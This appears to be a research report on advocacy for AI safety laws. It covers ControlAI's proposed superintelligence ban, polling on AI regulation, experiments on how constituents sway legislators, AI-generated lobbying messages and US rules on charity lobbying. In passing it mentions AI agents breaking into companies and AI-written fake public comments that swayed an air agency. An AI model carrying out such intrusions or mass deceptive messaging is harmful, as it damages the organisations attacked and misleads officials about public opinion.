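**Rival states.** ControlAI accepts that one country cannot solve the problem alone. It wants some countries to pass their own bans and then build support for a treaty. The UK draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections, and to hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on this. The draft does not explain how inspectors would verify that the United States or China was complying.

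ControlAI's deeper reply is that no country would win a race to build superintelligence, because none could control it. If governments believed this, each would have a reason to stop even if it distrusted the others. But a government still has a reason to continue if it thinks it could control a superintelligence, or if it thinks its rival believes it can. The dispute over a ban therefore depends largely on whether people could keep control, and neither side can yet show that it is right. Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, so a treaty that includes the United States looks unlikely during his term.

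### The case for asking for less

Some lawmakers who worry about AI prefer measures that do not require a definition of superintelligence. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko has proposed cyber bill amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. John Birt has proposed a single cyber regulator with a wide remit, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Such bodies could gather evidence now, and Parliament could strengthen them later.

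ControlAI supports only policies that address extinction risk, so it rejects moratoriums on AI data centres. A reporting duty might let a government claim to have dealt with the danger while companies kept building more capable models. García Martínez is more flexible about details, and advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and concede the rest.

Experience in Westminster does not yet show which approach is better. NC12 was much narrower than a ban, but the government declined to support it too. Ministers have also resisted the single regulator. In the United States, by contrast, three states passed frontier AI laws after sponsors dropped stricter duties, though the largest developers' support may also have helped.

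The Jakarta Post opinion article *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the fate of the British ban matters less than how politicians now talk about AI. Governments accept economic costs more readily when they see a security threat. Burnham's November announcements fit that argument, and his aims for the G20 leave room for binding duties to report incidents and accept independent checks. ControlAI's 125 signatories could support such duties without changing their position, because the statement they signed asked for binding regulation and did not mention a ban.

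## How much public support is there, and what increases it?

Most people in the United States and the United Kingdom tell pollsters they want rules for AI, but very few name AI as the issue that matters most to their vote. A campaign for an AI bill usually starts with plenty of support but little salience (how much the issue matters to people), so persuading people that AI needs rules is probably easier than getting them to care more about the issue.

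### What the 97% figure means

Advocates often claim that 97% of Americans want AI rules. The number comes from a nationally representative survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology. The interviews took place from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. When Gallup asked who should write them, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own. (The total exceeds 100%, so people could evidently pick more than one.) This implies about 43% of adults wanted rules but did not choose the government to write them. The 97% figure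 is good evidence that almost nobody wants AI to be free of all rules, but it does not show that 97% would support California's SB 53 or any other law.

Another question in the same survey is more useful to advocates because it includes a tradeoff. Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

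Even this question probably overstates support for a new law. The word "maintaining" may suggest that the rules already exist, and the question combines AI safety with data security, which worries many people who have never thought about frontier models. It also omits how much slower development would be. Of the same adults, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so opponents of regulation have a popular argument too.

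### How wording changes the answer

People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, especially if they know little about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. Pew Research Center asked one group of Americans whether they agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, and 55% did. When Pew asked another group to choose between military strength and diplomacy, only 33% chose strength.

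Many AI surveys ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019) reports that an overwhelming majority of Americans agreed that AI and robots "require careful management". That statement mentions no drawback, and it is hard to imagine what someone who disagreed would want instead. In the questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rate how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", which also mentions no drawback. The next question, about working with other countries, mentions the loss of national sovereignty as a drawback.

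The alternatives on offer matter too. Two American polls asked about almost the same policy, a government check on AI models before release, and got very different answers:

- In a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran, 73% favoured mandatory safety measures plus approval by a government board before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The alternative was no regulation of developers at all, which 7% chose.
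- Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release. Only 48% chose the government, compared with 72% for independent experts and 37% for each company.

The two policies differ, since a board could approve a model that somebody else had tested, but much of the 25-point gap probably comes from the answers people could choose. Gallup offered independent testers as an option, whereas in the AI Policy Institute's poll the only alternative to a government board was to leave developers unregulated. The institute favours stricter rules, which is a reason to read its wording closely.

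Few polls present the case against regulation at any length. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did so in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal in the survey would require AI programs to pass a government test before they could help decide matters such as hiring, lending or medical care. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but large majorities in both parties still supported the rules.

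People can evidently accept an objection to the law and still want it. A survey that includes objections gives better evidence of support than a one-sided question, because opponents of a real bill will raise the same objections. But the survey's questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) also told people about AI programs that had broken regulations, given wrong information or treated some groups unfairly, which may have raised support.

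Some polls find weaker support. In a survey of Americans by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos on 27–29 June 2025, only a plurality preferred greater regulation (Smeltz and El Baz, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*). That survey also covered quantum technology, which few people know much about.

### British polls

García Martínez reports that in a YouGov poll of the British public, commissioned by ControlAI, 79% supported creating a UK AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. She doesn't give the questions, sample size or dates. Her summary mentions no downsides to either proposal, and "prove" could mean anything from a company's own tests to a standard that no model could meet. A lawmaker who hears these numbers should ask for YouGov's tables. YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, which requires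 its members to publish the wording and tables behind results that become public.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it. Feeling more comfortable is a weaker commitment than supporting a particular law. But these two British research bodies have less at stake than ControlAI, so the result suggests that ControlAI's sponsorship did not create the majority in its poll.

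### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Pew surveyed 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October 2026 (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*), and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Other pollsters got much higher or lower figures by asking about importance differently. One poll asked registered voters how urgent federal action was (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*). Another asked people to choose their first and second priorities (Puck, 2026, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*), and an NBC News poll in October asked for the single most important issue (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*).

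| What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent | Fox News |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | 44%, against 84% for the economy | Hartig |
| Which two issues matter most? | AI first for 1%, first or second for 4% | Puck |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centres, 3% | Reason |

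Voters can call every issue urgent, so asking whether AI regulation is urgent shows little about what they would give up for it. In Puck's poll, 46% put the cost of living first or second, and AI tied for tenth place with taxes and drug abuse. An advocate who tells a legislator that 77% of voters consider AI regulation urgent should expect the legislator's pollster to have the 1% figure.

AI has probably become a more important issue to the public since 2025, although few comparable rankings exist for that year. The clearest change is in opinion on data centres, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models. Reason calls them "a practical non-issue" in 2025. Opposition to them rose from 49% in early 2026 to 61% by the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

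### What the November exit poll measured

Lau and colleagues see a mandate for AI policy in the election results, and describe an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Their description combines two issues, but according to Reason, voters rated how much the narrower topic of "AI data centers" mattered to their vote. Someone who worries about electricity bills and has no view on frontier models could easily rate it as important.

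CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, since news outlets share exit polling. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), for example, uses a poll of tens of thousands of voters that the firm SSRS conducted for several outlets. Random sampling error is a minor concern with a sample that large, and the meaning of the question matters much more.

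"More than half" is also a low share for this kind of question. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers asked people to explain in their own words:

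- 28% mentioned the environment.
- 15% mentioned noise or other effects on their quality of life.
- 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.
- 10% mentioned utility costs.

In November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of data centres won 39 of them by Reason's count, or 40 by Talking Points Memo's. But those voters were restricting construction near their homes, and an incident-reporting law would do nothing about noise or the water supply, so a frontier safety campaign can't assume they are supporters. CBS does find that voters who think AI does more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data centre.

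### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

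Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation. A campaign that warns about extinction therefore probably does little to reduce public concern about immediate harms. However, people were much more concerned about those harms than about extinction throughout, so such a campaign doesn't focus on what worries most people most.

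The experiments measured concern soon after people read a few headlines. Legislators are in a different position because they have limited committee time and bargain over what goes into each bill. In Illinois, the sponsor dropped child protection duties from the compromise and kept the duties on catastrophic risk. The companies' demands probably explain this better than distraction does, but an experiment on the public can't rule out distraction.

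### Which arguments and messengers persuade?

Campaigns for AI laws mostly rely on four arguments: child safety, jobs, loss of control and national security. Published experiments do not yet rank them reliably by how persuasive they are. Polls show which worries are already common, but not which argument would change someone's mind. For example, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A campaign could use that worry to attract attention, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not protect jobs, so people who join for that reason may leave when they read the bill.

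The drawback of the national security argument is that opponents of regulation can use it too. Supporters can point to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but opponents can argue that rules would let China get ahead. The loss-of-control argument fits the frontier laws best, because their definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control and because AI agents have now broken into real companies. Before those break-ins, when many people knew AI only as a chatbot, it was the hardest argument to make.

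Evidence from US election campaigns suggests that advocates shouldn't be too confident that they can pick the best message in advance. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 political advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 elections. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted which ones worked only to a limited extent, and what worked varied with the context.

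A campaign needs a large sample to detect a small difference between messages. If 60% of people support a bill after reading one message, the campaign would need about 4,100 people per message to reliably detect that another message raises support to 63%. With 500 people per message, it could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more. If a volunteer group tests two leaflets on a few hundred people, the difference it finds will mostly be due to chance.

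Reading a detailed argument may have a lasting effect on opinion. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read opinion articles on policy. Reading one moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect persisted for at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. But the researchers gave people the articles, and most of the public would never open them.

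Advertising reaches more people, but its effects may fade quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and how heavily a Texas governor's campaign advertised on television in different areas. The advertising strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect soon disappeared. A campaign for AI laws with money for one burst of advertising would probably do better to run it shortly before a decision than months earlier.

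Public support also depends on who delivers the message, particularly when a party leader has taken a side. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave American partisans arguments on 24 policy issues, and sometimes also told them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposing position. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument was about as persuasive whether or not people were told that the leader disagreed. Trump's dismissal of fears about AI as a "hoax" may therefore lower Republican support without making Republicans less responsive to evidence.

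### What campaigns do to build support

Campaigns use coalitions, local events, online creators and open letters, and the evidence for these methods is uneven.

Coalitions bring together groups that disagree about other things. In 2025, parents' organisations, doctors and social conservatives all opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A conservative voter may well trust a church group more than an AI nonprofit. However, nobody has measured how much that coalition changed public opinion, and its members united against a bill, which is easier than agreeing on what a law should contain.

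The evidence for local events is better, though it comes from another movement. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, so attendance depended partly on luck. Where the weather was good, the movement became stronger, its positions gained more public support, and Republicans won more votes the next year.

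Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which local pressure pushed candidates in both parties to distance themselves from data centre projects that their leaders had courted. Residents can see and hear a nearby data centre, but a frontier model has no such local presence, so organisers of a meeting about one need another local connection, such as a hospital or utility that an AI agent could attack.

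Online creators may be more persuasive than a campaign's own advertisements. In a field experiment during the 2024 US election, Kirill Chmel, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators for about five months. The researchers also paid some participants to keep watching. In that group, people who followed either political or mostly apolitical creators adopted more liberal policy positions. Each political video from the mostly apolitical creators had more effect, apparently because viewers trusted those creators more. That is a reason for a campaign for AI laws to approach a popular science or parenting channel before a political one. The payments made people watch far more than they otherwise would, so a single sponsored video would probably do much less.

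Open letters mainly show that well-known people share a concern. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures and wide press coverage, but the leading laboratories did not pause. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, published two months later, has stayed in use longer because ControlAI shows lawmakers its list of signatories. There was no control group for either letter, so any effect on public opinion is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, released only months earlier.

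### Party differences and the risk of polarisation

Democratic and Republican voters differ less over whether to regulate AI than over how much it matters. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and found that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents would support a formal government review process for AI models, the Star-Telegram reports. The gap between the parties was 12 points. It was 20 points in Pew's October survey, where 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. Republican legislators therefore represent many voters who would accept AI rules but fewer who would vote against a legislator for opposing them.

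Data centres may now be turning AI into a Democratic issue. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats opposed having one nearby, but so did 52% of Republicans. By November, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in an exit poll by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on data centres, so the figure needs some caution. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against them.

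Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters became more sceptical of climate change partly in reaction to prominent Democrats' messages in the news. Republican voters could turn against AI regulation in the same way if most of the politicians they hear calling for it are Democrats. Attacking Republicans over data centres may draw attention to AI for one election, but a federal AI law will need Republican votes in the Senate. Campaigners who want that law have good reason to recruit Republican sponsors, clergy and security officials to make the case to Republican audiences before voters associate the issue with one party.

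## When does public support change legislators' votes?

Public support can change a legislator's vote, mostly when the legislator learns what constituents think about a particular bill. Even a large national majority often has little effect by itself.

### How often does the law match majority opinion?

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support in each US state for 39 policies in areas such as health care, education and law enforcement. States were more likely to have a policy if more of their residents wanted it, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

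Those two findings are compatible. Suppose support for a policy is 55% in one state, 65% in a second and 75% in a third, and only the third adopts it. Opinion has made a difference, but two of the three states still lack a law that most of their residents want. AI rules may be in a similar position. Judging by national polls, most residents in every state probably support them, but only three states have frontier laws.

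The match with public opinion was closer on issues that got more public attention and in states with more professional legislatures, which pay their members more, sit for longer and employ more staff. Legislators have more reason to follow an opinion that voters will remember, and staff can help them find out what voters think. These findings are correlations, though. AI also still ranks low among voters' priorities.

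In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws challenged this way in ten states with the referendum results in their districts. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. The rate is probably higher for ordinary laws, since every law in the sample had provoked enough opposition to start a petition.

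When legislators' ideology conflicted with their district's opinion, they voted with their ideology 72% of the time and with the district 28%. They were no more likely to vote with the district when they held competitive seats, could run again, or had bills that attracted more media attention. Matsusaka concludes that elections work mainly by selecting people who already share their voters' ideology. If he is right, helping to elect a supporter of AI rules may do more than pressing an opponent to vote for them.

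His result on media attention seems to contradict the finding that salience helps. This may be because a law has to be fairly well known before it attracts a petition, so his sample contains few obscure laws.

Matsusaka also notes that early polls on ballot measures predict the final result poorly. Legislators therefore have reason to doubt that public support for AI rules would survive a well-funded opposition campaign.

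### Why legislators misjudge their constituents

Legislators can't follow public opinion if they misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One likely cause is that conservative constituents contacted politicians more often, which made conservative views seem more common than they were.

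People also tend to assume that others agree with them. Alex Furnas studies this tendency among political elites, and the results he discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center support this second explanation more than the idea of a general conservative bias.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional aides also often misjudged opinion in their own districts and states. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors.

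None of these surveys of politicians and aides asked about AI. But if the same biases apply, a Republican legislator who dislikes regulation may not know that most Republican voters tell pollsters they want AI rules, and an advocate could try to correct that mistake.

### Does telling them help?

Learning their constituents' opinion changed how some legislators voted in New Mexico. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

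The letters could lower a legislator's support for the proposals as well as raise it, since the legislator might learn that the district was less keen than expected. An advocate who sends every member a district poll therefore risks losing votes in districts where support is weak.

The experiment's original result stands, but it comes from one small legislature in one session. There is too little evidence to say that the information also spread between legislators. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and concluded that legislators had passed the information on to like-minded colleagues, which made the total effect about twice as large. He no longer had enough evidence for this after correcting a coding error in 2016 that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology.

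A later, larger attempt did much worse. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

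The two studies differ in ways that matter to an advocate. In New Mexico, the researchers sent each legislator the local result on proposals that were about to come to a vote. Kalla and Porter asked legislators to go and find information that came from a 2016 national survey and was not tied to an imminent decision. They also measured beliefs rather than votes. And with so few people opening the dashboard, they had little chance of detecting a modest improvement. (Even 11% of all 2,346 legislators would be only about 260 people.)

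The safer lesson from the dashboard is to give legislators one relevant number, in the message itself, while the bill is still undecided. The dashboard is not evidence that legislators are indifferent to voters' opinions.

### Turning a national poll into a district estimate

Few volunteer groups can afford to poll every district, and a national poll includes too few people from each district to measure opinion there. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey had 1,007 respondents, or about two per US House district. But it reported results by party, which is enough for a rough estimate of a district's opinion.

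Take a district where 30% of likely voters are Democrats, 45% are Republicans and 25% are independents. Nationally, 76%, 64% and 63% of those groups supported a formal government review process for AI models. Weighting each group by its share of the district gives:

(0.30 × 76) + (0.45 × 64) + (0.25 × 63) = 67.35

About 67% of the district's likely voters would support a review process if they resemble members of the same party elsewhere. If each group made up about a third of the sample, random sampling error would be about 3 points either way.

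That margin is too small, because a district's voters may differ from their party's voters nationally. For example, Republicans in a district with a large AI company might be 10 points less supportive than Republicans nationally, which would lower the estimate by 4.5 points. If districts typically differ by about 4 points from what party alone predicts, the full margin is about 8 points, and support could be between 59% and 75%. The 4-point figure is an assumption, which a campaign could check by polling a few districts and comparing the results with its estimates.

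Lax and Phillips used a more elaborate version of this method, called multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model first estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age, race, education and state. The researcher then weights those estimates by how many people of each type live in a place, according to census data. The method gives better estimates from a small sample, but it tends to pull the estimates for unusual places towards the average.

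A poll with an 8-point margin of error may still be useful. If Butler and Nickerson spread their survey evenly across New Mexico's 70 House districts, each district had about 153 respondents, which also gives a margin of about 8 points. A new poll of 400 people in one district would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

The wording of the poll question can cause a larger error than any of this, and weighting by district doesn't correct it. The honest way to present the result is as "an estimate from a national poll", with the exact question, the margin of error and the name of whoever paid for it. A legislator who thinks it came from a local survey will feel misled when they learn it didn't.

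### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan tested whether messages from constituents change votes. He worked with a New Hampshire campaign for smoke-free workplaces and randomly chose which legislators its supporters would email. He reported in 2009 that the emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points on a key vote.

In a later study, *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned some Michigan state legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

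Both effects are large for such a cheap method, but uncertain. Michigan has only 148 legislators, and a trial that split them all into two equal groups could have a standard error of up to about 8 points, though adjusting for party would reduce it. The true effect could therefore be much smaller than 12 points, or larger.

The settings also made it easier for constituents to influence votes. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing roughly 3,400 people, so a few emails on one bill stand out. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 people and hears from many of them every day. And the president was not telling his party what position to take on smoke-free workplaces or bullying.

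The professional lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments had no detectable effect. Constituents' calls may have worked because, like the New Mexico letters, they gave legislators new information about their districts. If so, calls should have less effect on a member who has already heard plenty about AI. Constituents can also vote a legislator out, which visiting lobbyists usually can't, but Matsusaka found little sign that fear of losing a seat drives individual votes.

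Even an effect as large as Michigan's would rarely decide a bill alone. If a committee has four undecided members, raising each one's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points gains about half a vote on average. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, so calls before the final vote could not have gained any votes. Calls would have been more likely to matter while the sponsor was still negotiating the text.

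### What did ControlAI's messages achieve?

ControlAI gives its supporters online tools for contacting lawmakers about superintelligence. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reports that more than 30,000 people used these tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. That is about five messages per person, so counting messages would overstate how many constituents took part.

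Most of the messages seem to have gone to American lawmakers. lgonza and a co-author put the UK total at just over 10,000 emails by May 2026 and estimate that these led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement. That is one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and 4% to 8% of the campaign's 125 signatories.

The estimate is weak because nobody knows who would have signed without the emails. Some of those 5 to 10 might have agreed anyway after reading about AI in the news or talking to a colleague. The estimate could instead be too low if emails made other lawmakers more willing to accept a briefing and the campaign credited their signatures to the briefing. The figure also depends on ControlAI's own knowledge of why people signed.

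A signature is also much easier to give than a vote. Greenpeace UK's campaign before the 2024 election had 2,500 trained volunteers and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but lgonza and a co-author describe its direct engagement with Parliament as modest. Even with many supporters, a campaign has to ask MPs for commitments to get them.

ControlAI could better test the effect of its emails by randomizing when subscribers send them. Excluding ministers and those who have already signed leaves about 500 MPs. The group could ask subscribers in a randomly chosen half of those MPs' constituencies to write now, and the rest to write three months later. It has roughly 50,000 UK subscribers, or about 77 per constituency, so if one in ten wrote, each MP in the first group would get about eight emails.

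Staff would have to offer briefings to both groups on the same terms, ideally without knowing which MPs were in which group. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success and compare the two full groups, including MPs whose constituents never wrote.

Signatures would be a poor main outcome for this trial because they are too rare. If 2% of the MPs in the waiting group signed within three months, a trial with 250 MPs per group could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 7%. That would take 12 or 13 extra signatures, more than ControlAI's emails have supposedly ever produced. Accepting a briefing would be a better measure because it is more common. If 20% of the waiting group accepted one, the trial could detect a rise to about 31%.

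### Letters, calls, meetings and local leaders

No published experiment appears to have compared all the main ways of contacting a legislator. Congressional staff regularly tell the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises their offices, that visits and personal messages influence an undecided member more than form letters do. Their view is plausible, but aides may not know what changes a member's mind, and they have an obvious reason to discourage bulk mail.

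| Contact | What the office learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Form letter | Roughly how many constituents will click to support a position | Costs the sender almost nothing, so it shows little commitment |
| Personal letter or email | Why the issue matters to someone in the district | Few supporters will write one |
| Phone call | That someone cares enough to speak to a stranger about the bill | Staff may record only "for" or "against" |
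| District meeting | The constituent's answers to the legislator's own questions | Hard to get with a member of Congress |
| Local opinion leader | How the bill would affect a hospital, employer or police force | Speaks for an institution, not for most voters |

Advocates can find it hard to meet senior officials. In a study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials made time for the donors three to four times as often. State legislators are usually easier to meet, which is another reason for volunteers to start with them.

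A campaign with limited time could reasonably ask most supporters to call or write in their own words, and reserve meetings for people with relevant experience. For example, a hospital's head of cybersecurity can explain how an AI agent inside the hospital's network might harm patients, which is more useful to a legislator than their opinion on human extinction.

Constituents should contact legislators before they take a public position. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes (2016) found that officials considered constituents less well informed when those constituents disagreed with them. Officials who had just explained their own position dismissed opposing views even more readily.

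### Messages written by machines

Language models make it easy to send thousands of messages that all look different, so an office can no longer spot bulk mail by its identical wording. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this by sending more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Reply rates for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points. Legislators evidently discounted the machine-written emails very little, most likely because they couldn't tell them from the students' emails. However, the experiment measured replies rather than votes, and offices have had several years since then to become suspicious.

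Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, reports that at least 20,000 fake comments generated by AI reached Southern California's main air pollution agency. They appear to have contributed to its decision to drop a plan to phase out gas appliances. In response, state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which would exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in California's public records and open meetings laws. Weinberg notes that it would be hard to verify which comments come from people.

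Those comments went to an agency, and there is little good evidence on how legislators' offices now treat messages they suspect are AI-generated. If offices start to ignore any email that might be automated, real constituents will lose influence too. Offices should trust calls and meetings more for now, though voice models may soon lead them to doubt calls too.

A campaign to restrict AI would be hurt more than most campaigns if a legislator caught it sending machine-written mail. It can protect itself by asking each supporter to give a name and home address, write a sentence or two about why the bill matters to them, and agree to a call from the legislator's office.

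## What lobbying are charities and volunteers allowed to do?

American charities may lobby for AI laws, but federal tax law limits how much they can do and forbids them to support or oppose candidates. Volunteers who contact legislators on their own behalf face almost no restrictions. A group that pays people to lobby may also have to register, under rules that vary widely between states.

### Education, lobbying and electioneering

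Most US charities are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, and their donors can usually deduct gifts. The law sets different rules for four of these charities' activities.

| Activity | AI example | May a 501(c)(3) charity do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Publishing a report on how AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Direct lobbying | Asking a California senator to vote for a bill that sets a 48-hour deadline for incident reports | Yes, up to a limit |
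| Grassroots lobbying | Emailing the public to ask them to call the senator about that bill | Yes, up to a lower limit |
| Electioneering | Urging people to vote against the senator for opposing the bill | Never |

A federal regulation, eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, gives the most precise definitions. Direct lobbying means giving a legislator or legislative employee a view on specific legislation. It also includes approaching another official, such as a governor, if the main purpose is to influence legislation. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public a view on specific legislation and encouraging them to act on it.

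A message encourages action if it does any of the following:

- tells people to contact a legislator or another official involved in the legislation;
- gives a legislator's phone number or address;
- supplies a petition or postcard to send;
- identifies legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or members of the committee considering it.

A charity could therefore send 10,000 people a newsletter praising an AI audit bill, and this would not usually count as grassroots lobbying. It usually would count if the newsletter also listed the undecided senators, even if it didn't ask anyone to call them.

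Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. If a charity asks people in Ohio to write to their legislators in favour of a law like California's SB 53, it is lobbying even if no such bill exists in Ohio. Asking an agency to write a rule under an existing law is not lobbying for tax purposes, so a charity could press New York's new AI office to require reports of break-ins without this counting towards its lobbying limit. Voters act as the legislature in a ballot measure, so asking them to vote against a data centre measure is direct lobbying.

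### How much may a charity spend?

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has set no percentage limit and considers all the circumstances, including the charity's spending and the time its staff and volunteers give. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) traces a common 5% rule of thumb to a 1950s court decision based on time and effort. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe a 5% tax on its lobbying spending.

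Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the expenditure test, often called the 501(h) election. They file Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice lasts until they revoke it. Churches and private foundations cannot use this test. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
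| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Above $17 million | $1 million |

For a charity that spends $1.2 million a year on its purposes, including its lobbying, the limit is:

(20% × $500,000) + (15% × $500,000) + (10% × $200,000) = $100,000 + $75,000 + $20,000 = $195,000

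Under *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, the charity may spend at most a quarter of its $195,000 lobbying limit, or $48,750, on grassroots lobbying. It could spend the full $195,000 on direct lobbying if it did no grassroots lobbying.

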